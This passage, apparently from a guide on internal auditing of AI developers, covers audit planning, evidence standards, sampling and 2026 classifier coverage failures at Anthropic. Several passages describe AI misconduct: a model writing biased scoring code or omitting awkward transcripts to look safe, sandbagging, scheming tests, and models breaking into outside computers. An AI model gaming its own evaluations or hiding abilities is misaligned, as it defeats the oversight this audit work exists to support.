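At the governance level, auditors find out who made a decision and what they knew at the time. They read minutes and interview the people involved, looking for releases that went ahead despite an unresolved objection. They can also ask for an example of the safety framework stopping or changing a release. If nobody can produce one, the framework may never have affected a decision. This is the cheapest level, it barely slows a release, and its findings stay valid the longest. However, a company can keep good records while its technical controls fail.

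Gomez and colleagues use the example of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that hackers broke into in 2017. The company had risk registers and written procedures for handling incidents, but left a known software flaw unpatched. Technology Decisions' *US Senate delivers scathing report on Equifax breach* reports that company policy gave the IT department 48 hours to patch critical flaws. Equifax had known about this one for at least two months when the breach began.

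The paperwork was less sound than the example suggests, though. The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* blamed unclear lines of authority for an "execution gap" between writing IT policy and carrying it out. A good governance audit might have found the unclear lines of authority. A 2015 audit did find that Equifax wasn't following its patching policy, but no later audit checked whether it had improved.

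A developer with a small budget would learn more by auditing one serious risk at all three levels than by staying at the governance level, even if that meant covering fewer risks. Governance audits may still appeal because they are cheap and cause no friction. Gomez and colleagues give combined audits the highest total cost but expect their findings to last, because an audit at one level can reveal a problem missed at another.

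### Who does the work

A company can employ its auditors, hire a firm to provide them, or keep a small team that brings in specialists, which auditors call co-sourcing. Gomez and colleagues rate the risks of each arrangement:

| Team | Risk to independence | Risk of lacking skills | Risk to information security | Risk of high cost or inflexibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
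| Co-sourced | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Outsourced | Low | Medium | High | Medium |

In-house auditors know the company, can follow a repair for months and never need to take sensitive material outside. But outsiders may doubt a company's audit of itself, and auditors recruited from the safety teams may have to wait before they can examine their old projects. An outsourced team is quick to set up and has seen how other companies work, but it doesn't know the developer's technology and needs either a lot of secret material or a narrower audit. It may also want to sell the company consulting or software. A young company can start with an outside firm and bring the work in-house later. Monzo, a British online bank, went from fully outsourced internal audit in 2018 to a largely in-house team by 2024.

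Gomez and colleagues prefer an internal chief audit executive who can call on outside specialists. The executive provides continuity and decides which risks matter most, while the specialists supply skills that the company needs for only a few weeks. The most sensitive evidence can stay with the internal team, or with the executive alone. Involving outsiders also makes the findings more credible to people who don't trust the company.

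These are sensible reasons, but the ratings are the authors' judgement, and the low rating for risk to independence depends on somebody governing the arrangement properly. Letting the chief audit executive decide what the specialists see protects secrets but limits what the specialists can contradict. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, it worked mainly from the company's answers to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence. METR could say where the evidence looked strong or limited, but a reader who saw only its name might assume that it had checked more than it had.

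The arrangement also depends on finding a chief audit executive who understands models well enough to ask specialists the right questions. Recent job adverts suggest that developers are hiring mainly for other skills. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity & Technology Audit Leader* describes building an internal audit team "from the ground up" and lists the post under Finance. Encouragingly, the job covers model governance and involves working with system logs and code repositories. OpenAI asks for at least 12 to 15 years of experience in fields such as cybersecurity or technology audit, and for some knowledge of AI risks, but doesn't mention evaluating dangerous capabilities. It offers up to $380,000 plus equity, although owning shares gives an auditor a conflict of interest. OpenAI's *Operations & Compliance Audit Leader* and *Finance and Operations Audit Leader* adverts are for more conventional audit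 work.

*Head of IT SOX*, a job advert from Anthropic, describes a post that reports to the company's head of internal audit. "SOX" is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the American law that makes listed companies assess their controls over financial reporting. The post covers the IT systems behind the accounts, as one would expect before a stock-market listing. The person hired will also design and implement some of the controls they test, which the IIA's independence rules are meant to prevent. The advert doesn't say whether Anthropic's auditors also look at model safety.

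A stronger objection is that an internal auditor works for the board, and the public may need an auditor who doesn't. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, called for independent outside audits of the most advanced models. Fortune also reported that listed companies have a financial reason to employ auditors to assess model risks. If they don't and something later goes wrong, a fall in their share price could lead to lawsuits or prosecution.

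An internal chief audit executive should still plan the year's work, because an outsider can hardly choose what to examine without knowing what the company has. But the board committee should approve the choice of specialists and let the specialists report directly to it about any evidence they asked for and didn't get. Outside audits for the public would need their own terms and shouldn't depend on the executive's permission.

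### What the auditors may see

Unrestricted access for auditors carries a risk at an AI developer, because each extra person who can reach a model's weights is another person whom a spy could bribe or hack. Gomez and colleagues therefore separate four kinds of information. Suppose that a company's policy allows 40 named researchers to use an unreleased model:

- Structural information includes policies, organisation charts and board minutes. An auditor who sees it learns that the rule exists and who is responsible for it. A leak would do little harm beyond embarrassment.
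- Procedural information covers working instructions, system designs and evaluation methods. The auditor can now judge whether the approval process would keep other people out if everyone followed it. An attacker could use the same documents to plan a way around it.
- Operational information comes from interviews, demonstrations and incident records. An engineer mentions that two teams share a login because approvals take too long.
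- Technical information includes logs, code, evaluation data and the weights themselves. The login records show that 63 people have used the model.

An auditor who can't see the login records has to ask the team for a summary of them. The people who have let the rule slip write that summary, which is first-line documentation, and they may honestly report 40 approved accounts. If the auditor can't interview staff either, they have no reason to suspect that people share logins. Each restriction makes the audit depend more on what the team chose to write down. Gomez and colleagues note that in the 737 MAX case, Boeing had written procedures, but it took audits of actual operations to reveal that staff systematically failed to follow them.

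Auditors don't always need full access. METR reviewed OpenAI's method for testing whether somebody could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model with publicly released weights, to dangerous levels of capability. METR made useful recommendations from procedural documents alone, but those documents could support a conclusion only about the method. Auditors distinguish between reasonable assurance, which requires enough evidence to make a wrong conclusion unlikely, and limited assurance, which rests on less evidence. An auditor who has seen only procedures should offer limited assurance and state what evidence is missing.

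Developers can also reduce exposure without refusing access. Under tiered access, auditors see only what their part of the audit requires. General auditors get read-only copies of policies and governance records, while a few technical auditors can examine weights, attack logs and evaluation results. The technical auditors work in a clean room, a secure environment with no outside network connection, where the company disables the clipboard, external drives and screen capture so that no data can be exported. The company may also require auditors to come to headquarters for the most sensitive material.

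The company can also limit how long auditors have access and how much they can read. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models for scheming, OpenAI let it read their hidden reasoning for a fixed period and at a restricted rate. This gave Apollo enough access to look for signs of deception, but made it hard to copy the reasoning in bulk.

Clean rooms normally record everything an auditor does, which helps to catch leaks. If the team under review can read those records, it will know which files the auditors examined and can prepare its explanations. Security staff from another part of the company should hold the records, or the board committee should decide who may see them. Someone also has to check that the clean room contains all the real logs, using the kind of completeness test auditors would run anywhere else.

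### One year's plan

A hypothetical developer has 1,000 staff, a chief audit executive and five auditors. The executive spends most of the year supervising, planning and talking to the board, so the plan counts only the auditors' time. Five people working 52 weeks each make 260 auditor-weeks. Holidays, sick leave, training and meetings take 13 weeks per person, which leaves 195. The company is preparing to list its shares, so auditing financial controls takes another 60. Following up old findings takes 15, and the executive reserves 20 for urgent requests, which leaves 100 auditor-weeks for safety.

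The audit universe includes ten safety areas. To rank them, the executive adapts a scoring example from the IIA and rates each area from 1 to 5 on six factors. Impact is the average of the ratings for the worst plausible harm and for how much other controls rely on the area. Likelihood is a weighted average of the ratings for how weak the controls are (35%), how complex and fast-changing the area is (35%), how long ago anyone independent examined it (20%) and how concerned management is (10%). The score is impact plus likelihood, so it runs from 2 to 10.

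The cyber evaluations score 5 for both harm and reliance, so their impact is 5. Their likelihood is 0.35 × 3 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.20 × 5 + 0.10 × 3 = 4.1, which brings the total to 9.1. Three of the audit durations come from a sample plan by Gomez and colleagues, who allow 100 days (20 weeks) each for cyber evaluations and classifiers, and 80 days (16 weeks) for incident response. The other durations are invented.

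| Area and level | Harm | Reliance | Weak controls | Change | Time since audit | Concern | Score | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber evaluations (model) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 9.10 | 20 |
| Misuse classifiers (model) | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8.70 | 20 |
| Access to unreleased models (system) | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8.50 | 16 |
| Incident response (system) | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 8.25 | 16 |
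| Biology evaluations (model) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 8.00 | 20 |
| Release decisions (governance) | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 7.85 | 8 |
| Monitoring of customer use (system) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 7.55 | 16 |
| Weight security (system) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 7.55 | 24 |
| Training-data filters (model) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 6.65 | 12 |
| Staff reporting channel (governance) | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6.00 | 4 |

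All ten audits would take 156 weeks. The six with the highest scores need exactly the 100 weeks available, but only two of the auditors can do model-level work. Those two also handle most of the urgent requests, which leaves them 50 weeks for planned safety audits, and the three model-level audits among the top six need 60. The executive therefore drops the biology evaluations, which an outside group examined more than a year ago. This frees 20 weeks. The monitoring audit takes 16 of them, and the audit of the staff reporting channel takes the other four, mostly because no other audit is short enough to fit.

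The executive shows the draft to senior managers before it goes to the board, as the IIA recommends. They may know about a coming reorganisation that would make an audit pointless. They may also want an awkward audit dropped, so the board committee should receive the original draft along with any changes they asked for. The "concern" factor has a similar weakness, because it lowers the score of anything management feels confident about. It makes up only 10% of the likelihood score, so the effect is small. Release decisions got a 1 for concern, and even a 5 would have added only 0.4 to their likelihood score.

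The committee asks why the draft plan leaves out weight security. The executive explains that the area's rating of 2 for weak controls came from the security team's entry in the risk register, because that team hadn't yet let the auditors see its storage logs. A rating of 4 would raise the area's total from 7.55 to 8.25, the same as incident response. Weight security might have been left out of the plan because of a first-line document that nobody had checked.

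The committee tells the security team to provide access to the logs and pays an outside security firm for 24 weeks of work in a clean room at headquarters. An internal auditor needs four weeks to brief and supervise the firm, which come out of the time set aside for the reporting channel.

The approved plan has seven safety audits. It leaves out the biology evaluations, the training-data filters and the staff reporting channel. The first two are "high" risks on the IIA's example scale, where that category starts at 6.6. The IIA's standards require the executive to tell the board why a high-risk area is missing and whether anyone has restricted the auditors' access. According to the committee's minutes, the directors have only management's assurance this year that the biology evaluations work, and those evaluations would be audited next if money or a qualified auditor became available.

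## Testing documentation written by the team under review

Auditors starting on a plan like this one will spend much of their first week reading. For the classifier audit, the team that runs the classifier will send a description of how it works, a report on its performance and a diagram of the traffic it covers. That team chooses the documents and wants the audit to go well. The security team's rating of its own controls, which nearly kept weight security out of the plan, also came from a team with a stake in the result.

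Reviewers have good reasons to start with documentation written by the team under review. That team understands the system best, and an outsider might need months to work out from the code what a safeguard does. A review before a release may last only a week or two, and access rules often keep reviewers away from logs and weights. Some facts are recorded only in the team's documents, such as who approved a release and which objections they had read. Reviewers therefore need this documentation, but they can choose which parts of it to test.

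### How honest documents mislead

A safety document can mislead its readers without anyone lying. The most dangerous gap is a whole system that the team left out, because nothing on the page looks wrong. When a reviewer asks a team to describe its safeguards, the team naturally describes the places where it put them. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not consider the platforms on which contractors gave feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Models in internal use are also easy to miss because companies write many of their documents for a public release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, gives the example of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced abilities relevant to cyberattacks, which was available inside the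 company for at least six weeks before Anthropic announced it. Anyone who relied on published system cards during those weeks would not have known that the model existed.

Authors also describe the system they meant to build. "The classifier screens all requests" could describe the design, the code now running, or last month's traffic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* is more precise. The company wrote that it had extended its offline monitoring to "most other forms" of internal use of its frontier models as agents, and that it was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Someone summarising this for a board could easily drop "most" and turn "building" into "built". An auditor should ask which uses remain outside the monitoring and when the new controls went live.

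Selective reporting can mislead even when every number is correct. In a hypothetical case, a model can answer half of all possible questions about a dangerous subject, and company policy requires extra safeguards at 45%. A test with 100 random questions has about a 14% chance of producing a score below 45%. If the team tries six versions of the test, each with new questions, it has about a 58% chance of getting at least one score that low. The team may then sincerely decide that this version was the best designed and report only that one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely lets readers judge whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. Internal auditors can ask for the computing records of every test run, including those the team abandoned.

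Documentation also becomes outdated. For example, engineers may loosen a classifier's threshold without anyone updating the safeguard description. Teams often copy passages from one model's report into the next, which saves time but also carries over statements that nobody has rechecked.

Even a close reading won't reveal a mistaken assumption that the reviewer shares with the author. For example, both might believe that questions about pathogens measure the ability to help make a weapon, when they mostly measure general knowledge of microbiology. Three documents that agree may also all depend on one spreadsheet, and a reviewer who counts them as three independent pieces of evidence will be too confident.

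A newer problem is that the model under assessment may have produced some of the evidence. Staff can use it to write the scoring code, grade the answers and draft the report. It might omit from a summary the one transcript in which it behaved strangely, or write a script that counts crashed runs as wrong answers. Ordinary mistakes like these are hard to spot in fluent prose. A model with aims its developer did not intend could also use this work to make itself look safe. The reviewer should find out which text, code and grades came from the model, then recalculate the important figures from the raw records using code the model did not write. Having a second AI model do these checks is not enough, because it may share the first model's faults.

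### What studies have found

Researchers have measured how much developers disclose far more often than whether the disclosures are accurate. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) runs the best-known effort, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on 100 indicators. For one indicator, the researchers ask which of several methods the developer uses to acquire training data, such as crawling the web, licensing data or paying people to create it. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, the company's entry in the December 2025 edition, names several and cites an Anthropic document as the source. The average score across all companies in that edition was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier.

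A low score is reasonable evidence that a company's documents are incomplete, but a high score is harder to interpret because the scorers give credit for disclosure without checking it against internal records. A developer that forgot to list one of its data sources could still earn the point for disclosing them.

METR (2026) looked much more closely at a single document, reviewing the section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on whether AI could automate research and development. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of evidence that appeared later, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field of research. A director who read only the company's report would have had no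 way of knowing that its evidence was too weak to support the conclusion.

Part of the problem was Anthropic's survey of how its own staff used its models. METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and more detailed answer options. Small surveys can be weak evidence. If a company picked 20 of its 1,000 researchers at random and asked whether the model could do a junior colleague's job, and all 20 said no, then at 95% confidence up to 14% of the researchers, or about 140 people, might still say yes. Those might be the researchers who have learned to use the model best.

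One review can't show how often safety documents claim too much. No study seems to have checked a large set of system cards against the developers' records, and few outsiders could carry one out. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments still use only public information and products anyone can buy.

### Which evidence to believe

Financial auditors have spent decades deciding how far to trust documents from the people they audit. In the United States, their main rule on evidence is *AS 1105*, issued by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of listed companies. Many other countries use an international standard, ISA 500. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC) publishes the British edition, *ISA (UK) 500* (2020). Readers can assemble a ranking of evidence from the paragraphs of these standards, though neither contains an official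 one.

Both standards treat evidence that auditors obtain directly as more reliable than evidence they get secondhand, and a knowledgeable independent source as more reliable than one inside the company. Both give internal records more weight when the company has good controls over how people create and change them. The FRC also prefers a record written at the time to a later recollection. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) apply much the same tests and add that information is more reliable when other evidence corroborates it.

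The table applies these rules to the claim that a classifier screens every request, starting with the weakest evidence.

| Evidence | What the reviewer does | What it is worth |
|---|---|---|
| Asking staff | Asks an engineer whether the classifier screens every request | Can expose a problem, but cannot establish on its own that the control works |
| Reading documents | Reads the design and the log of changes to it | Better than memory, but may describe an intention |
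| Observing | Watches an engineer send a forbidden request and sees the classifier block it | Direct, but covers one moment, and people take more care when someone is watching |
| Drawing data independently | Takes a month of request and classifier records straight from the logging system | Covers the whole month if the logs are complete |
| Reperformance | Sends forbidden requests through each channel without warning the team | Tests the control itself, but only on the requests and channels that the reviewer tried |

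Asking staff ranks lowest because the PCAOB does not consider it sufficient on its own to conclude that a control works. It can still be the most useful part of an audit, because an engineer may mention something that no document contains, such as that the vendor tool doesn't go through the classifier. Reviewers should believe such admissions much more readily than reassurances.

The FRC warns that the order has other exceptions. A successful test in June is poor evidence about March, so the reviewer needs logs from that month. An outside evaluator who knows little biology may be a worse source than a staff biologist. The reviewer should usually combine methods and follow up any disagreement between their results.

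Reviewers need to take particular care with the opinions of experts the company employs. A risk assessment may depend on a staff biologist's opinion that the model gives little real help to someone making a weapon. Under the PCAOB's rules, an auditor using the work of a company's specialist would examine the specialist's data, assumptions and methods, and would want stronger evidence the more the company could influence the specialist's judgement. The FRC says auditors cannot ordinarily regard an expert whom the company employs as more objective than its other employees. A safety reviewer could have a second biologist read the same transcripts before seeing the first one's opinion.

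Reports from outside evaluators also lose some of their value if they reach the reviewer through the team. When a company gives American auditors electronic information that it received from somebody else, the auditors must find out where it came from and either test whether the company changed it or test the controls that would prevent a change. This rule applies to audits of financial years that began on or after December 15, 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). A safety reviewer can usually just ask the evaluator for the original.

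The international standard may change soon. The *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2026) would redefine audit evidence for a digital environment and strengthen the requirements for judging whether information is reliable. The IAASB, the board that writes the standard, published the proposal in August 2026 and is taking comments until December 15. It chose general principles over rules for particular technologies, so a developer that adopts the ranking now probably won't have to rebuild it.

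### Tracing a claim to the raw records

A reviewer can't test every sentence in a 200-page report, and most of them don't matter to the decision, so it is more useful to examine the report claim by claim. *A Safety-Claim Audit Framework for Frontier AI Documentation* (Samadi, 2026) provides templates for reading system cards this way because, Samadi argues, they don't verify safety by themselves but do make claims that others can inspect.

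Suppose a release memo contains two claims. The first is that the release version of the model answered 42% of a set of virology questions correctly, below the company's 45% threshold for extra safeguards. The second is that a classifier screens all traffic and blocks 96% of dangerous biology requests. The memo and the details that follow from it are invented.

The reviewer starts by listing each claim that would change the decision if it were false. These two sentences contain four: the score, the version, the coverage of the classifier and its success rate. Splitting them up helps because a team may have excellent evidence for the 96% and none for "all traffic". The reviewer then writes down what evidence the team has offered for each claim, which for "all traffic" is a diagram, and where it belongs in the ranking.

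Next the reviewer checks the score against the raw records of the model's 200 runs, taken from the test system. The model answered 84 correctly, which does make 42%. But 11 of the runs crashed before the model could answer, and the scoring script, which the model had written, counted them as wrong. The reviewer reruns those 11 and the model gets eight right, which raises its score to 92 out of 200, or 46%.

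The company can no longer use the test to argue that the model is below the threshold, but the result does not prove that the model is above it. With only 200 questions, a score of 46% is compatible with a true ability anywhere from about 39% to 53%. The team can run a longer test or add the safeguards, and the decision-maker should know which it did.

The other checks go better, except the one on the classifier's coverage. The file fingerprint in the test log matches the one in the release system, so the team tested the right version. The reviewer picked 60 of the team's 500 test requests at random and sent them again. The classifier blocked 57, which fits the claim of 96%.

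| Claim | Team's evidence | Reviewer's check | Result | Still on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model scored 42% | Evaluation report | Recounted the raw answers and reran 11 crashed runs | 46% | The questions measure the ability that matters |
| The team tested the release version | A line in the report | Compared file fingerprints | They match | Nobody altered the test log |
| The classifier screens all traffic | A diagram | Compared classifier records with server logs | About 2% of traffic goes around it | The server logs are complete |
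| It blocks 96% of dangerous requests | Results for 500 test requests | Sent 60 of them again | 57 blocked | Real attackers would write similar requests |

Reviewers leave out the last column more often than any other. It should go to the decision-maker with the rest of the table because it lists the ways the reviewer could still be wrong. If a claim is taken on trust because someone refused access, the board should also hear about the refusal. The Institute of Internal Auditors requires auditors to consider whether the missing evidence is itself a finding.

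The reviewer should keep enough notes for another competent person to repeat the work and get the same results, which is the institute's test for audit records. The raw data must also be preserved. Many logging systems delete old entries automatically, and the FRC advises auditors to ask a company to keep the data they will need. At an AI developer, the reviewer should make that request before choosing a sample, and should ask for more than the sample will include.

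### Sampling and the channel nobody listed

The number of items a reviewer should check depends on the failure rate they want to rule out. If a share *p* of all items is faulty, the chance that *n* random items include no faulty ones is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A reviewer who finds no faulty items can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below *p* if the sample is large enough to make that chance less than 5%.

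To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%, a reviewer needs to check 59 items and find no failures, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.049. For a rate below 1%, the reviewer needs 299 items with no failures, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495. A reviewer who wants to allow for one failure and still claim a rate below 5% has to plan for 93 items from the start.

The items must also be chosen at random. If the team picks 59 transcripts to show the reviewer, a perfect result is evidence about only those 59. The PCAOB applies the same rule to items that auditors themselves choose because they look risky or important. Checking such items is often sensible, but auditors cannot project the results to the items they did not check.

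The classifier in the memo gives another example, again with invented numbers. The developer handles 50 million exchanges with its models each month. The team's inventory lists six channels, including the consumer app and the interface for business customers, and these carry 49 million of the exchanges. A seventh channel, a tool that outside vendors use to try out new features, carries the other million. It isn't in the inventory, and its traffic never reaches the classifier.

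The reviewer draws 299 exchanges at random from the six listed channels and finds a classifier record for every one. The reviewer can therefore be confident that the classifier misses less than 1% of traffic on those channels. But the memo's claim was about all traffic, and the classifier misses 2% of that. Even checking all 49 million exchanges on the listed channels would not reveal the vendor tool, because it isn't on the list.

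Financial auditors have long faced this problem. The FRC explains that an auditor can't find out whether a company has understated its debts by checking the debts it recorded. The auditor instead looks at later payments, unpaid bills and suppliers' statements, and checks whether each one appears in the accounts. A completeness test of safety controls similarly starts with signs that someone used a system, then checks whether the team's documents include it.

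The servers that run the developer's models keep their own log of every exchange, whichever channel it came through. If the reviewer draws 150 exchanges at random from that log, about three will come from the vendor tool on average. The chance of drawing none is 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the reviewer has about a 95% chance of finding at least one exchange with no classifier record. The first sample was twice as large but could not have found one, because the list it was drawn from left those exchanges out.

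A sample is more likely to miss a smaller channel. If the vendor tool carried only 0.1% of traffic, 150 draws would have about a 14% chance of finding it, and the reviewer would need 2,995 draws for a 95% chance. But once the reviewer has the complete log, counting works better than sampling. The count would show 50 million exchanges and 49 million classifier records, and sorting the exchanges without records by channel would identify the vendor tool. The PCAOB suggests testing every item when auditors can automate the procedure effectively. Samples are better for questions that need human judgement, such as whether the classifier was right to let a particular request through.

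The server log might also be incomplete. The reviewer can compare it with records kept by people who have a different reason to be accurate, such as the finance department, which pays for the computers. A cluster that appears on the bill but never in the log needs an explanation. The reviewer can also send marked requests through obscure routes, such as an old test account or an internal research tool, and check whether they appear in the log.

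A failure rate below 1% can still mean almost 490,000 failures a month across 49 million exchanges. That may be tolerable for a filter against rude language. But if a single failure could help somebody make a weapon, the reviewer should find out what the failures have in common and whether an attacker could cause one on purpose. A random sample of ordinary traffic doesn't help much with that, because an attacker will keep trying until something works.

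### How banks challenge their models

Banks have faced a similar problem with the statistical models they use to price loans or estimate losses. The people who build a model also write the document justifying it, and another group has to decide whether to believe them. American regulators call good scrutiny of this kind "effective challenge".

The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* on April 17, 2026 as letter SR 26-2. It replaced SR 11-7, the 2011 letter that older guides cite. The new guidance defines effective challenge as critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes. These experts need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to get something changed. A reviewer who reads a report, finds it reasonable and signs it has not met this definition, nor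 has one who finds a serious error that everyone then ignores.

A bank's validators examine a model's design and the evidence for it, then compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default and 6% did, the error is clear however well the documentation is written. The validators also keep monitoring the model while it is in use, since markets and customers change.

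AI developers can copy most of this, but comparison with real outcomes is much harder for the risks that matter most. They can't wait for biological attacks to learn whether an evaluation was accurate. A reviewer can check predictions about observable events, such as how often outside testers get past the classifier or how well the next model scores on the same test, but these checks are partial substitutes at best. Because AI developers lack the check that banks use to expose persuasive but wrong documents, they need raw records and reruns more than banks do.

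Under the bank guidance, internal audit generally judges whether the validators' work is rigorous and whether staff follow the policies, rather than repeating that work. At an AI developer, the challengers would therefore do most of the reruns. Auditors would select some of the challengers' files and check whether they could reach the same results from the notes. If the challengers have never rerun anything, the auditors should record that as a finding, and they will have to rerun some tests themselves in the meantime.

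The agencies write in the guidance that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, rather than on the organisational structure of risk management. An executive at an AI developer might quote this to justify letting reviewers report to the head of research. But at banks, government examiners and data on actual losses can expose a reviewer who was too lenient. AI developers have much less of either, so their reviewers' independence depends more on organisational structure.

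No AI developer can claim official approval for borrowing these methods. The Federal Reserve expects the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The guidance also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies describe as novel and rapidly evolving. They planned to ask for public input on those systems but had not done so by July 2026, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

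### What a reviewer can afford to check

Developers can fairly reply that nobody has the time or money to retest everything. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) makes this argument about outside assessors. The forum, an association of leading AI developers, has an interest in the answer, but its points are sound. Repeating a full set of evaluations takes a lot of staff time and computing. Assessors may need prompts or infrastructure that the company can't safely share. Models also give different answers to the same question, so even a perfect repeat won't produce identical numbers.

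The forum advises rerunning tests whose results are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold. It reports that reruns often uncover problems such as errors in the original code, biased scoring or a model's sensitivity to small changes in wording. It also describes an option that takes less work, in which experts review a test's design without running it. They might notice that a hacking exercise measures skill at puzzles rather than hacking ability, but they could not have found the 11 crashed runs in the virology test, because nothing was wrong with its design.

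A team that knows the forum's selection rule also knows that results well below the threshold will never be rerun, which gives a careless or overeager team a reason to produce such results. Rerunning a few other results, chosen at random after the team submits its report, removes most of that incentive.

Limited resources are a much weaker reason to skip completeness tests. Comparing two counts may take an afternoon once somebody has access to the logs, and it can expose an entire unprotected channel. A company that says it lacks resources should at least run this quick test, since it finds the worst problem. Two reviewers with ten working days each might sensibly spend two of their 20 person-days extracting claims, three on completeness tests, six tracing claims to raw records, seven on reruns and two writing up. These numbers are only a guess at what a first review would need, and tracing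 claims will use up its six days quickly if the team's records are poor.

A reviewer can reasonably rely on the team's word in several situations. The reviewer can accept a claim that would not change the decision if it were false. Bad news is usually acceptable too, since a team has little reason to invent a failure of its own safeguard. Records from a system that the team cannot edit deserve considerable trust if someone has recently tested that system. Last quarter's check may still hold if the reviewer confirms that nothing relevant has changed since. If a model scores 5% on a test with a threshold of 45%, a few scoring errors will not change the result, although a model that hid its abilities could produce the same score.

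Reviewers will still have to rely on some of what the team tells them, however much a company spends. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for outside audits, which differ partly in how far the auditors depend on what the company tells them. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. An internal reviewer with good access can verify some points that outside auditors can't, but should be open about which claims they still take on trust.

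When a reviewer has little time left, the wording of a claim is often a good guide to what to test next. "We tested the classifier on 500 requests" is easy to check and would do limited harm if the real number were 480. A sentence with "all", "every", "none" or "only" should probably take priority, because its author is vouching for things that may not be in the file.

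## Safeguard failures of 2026 that internal review missed

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological-misuse classifiers had not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on its models. This gap was like the one for the fictional vendor tool in the classifier example, but it affected about twelve times as much traffic. That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI each discovered that models they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies already had staff and software looking for problems like these.

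### Eleven months without biological classifiers

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave readers good reasons to think that the company had covered the risk of its models helping individuals or small groups make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic wrote that it was assessing its activities as a whole, including models it ran only internally. Classifiers screened conversations with its more capable models in real time, and staff manually vetted users who were exempt from this screening. Anthropic rated the risk as "very low but not negligible".

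The Next Web reports that the classifiers had not run on any traffic from the feedback platforms since May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards. About 50,000 people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations, had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models on these platforms. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the lightly resourced attackers in Anthropic's basic weapons scenario.

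A software setting meant only for internal use caused the failure. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged. Anyone who checked the flags would have found none from these platforms, whether or not any contractor had misbehaved.

The gap ended in April 2026, after eleven months. The Next Web doesn't report how staff found it. That month, an outsider tipped off Anthropic about another failure involving the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a credential that lets software use a model. For about two weeks, the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

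Because the classifiers had left no flags, Anthropic had to search the stored transcripts directly. It used the model Claude Sonnet 5 to look for harmful biological content in everything people had written in them. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, and 378 came from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts chosen at random. They found a handful of conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

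Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company reasoned that serious help with a weapon would take repeated contact over weeks.

That is plausible, but the search was weakest where an attacker was most likely to be. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The attacker's questions would have looked like ordinary red-teaming, and staff read only 30 of those 378 transcripts. If a random 30 contain nothing bad, there could still be up to about 34 bad ones among the 378, at 95% confidence. Reading the other 348 would have been a small job for a company of Anthropic's size. The search also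 depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous conversations, and neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is reports how often it misses them.

A completeness test would have found the gap much earlier, because Anthropic's servers were handling an average of 12 million exchanges a month from these platforms and the classifiers had no record of any of them. Anthropic had written in its February report that it vetted users exempt from the classifiers, so an auditor could also have run a simpler check by asking for the list of exempt users and comparing it with the accounts on which the setting was active. Unless somebody had already noticed the problem, about 50,000 people would have been missing from the list. METR's outside review of the February report wouldn't have caught this, because it covered only the section on automated research.

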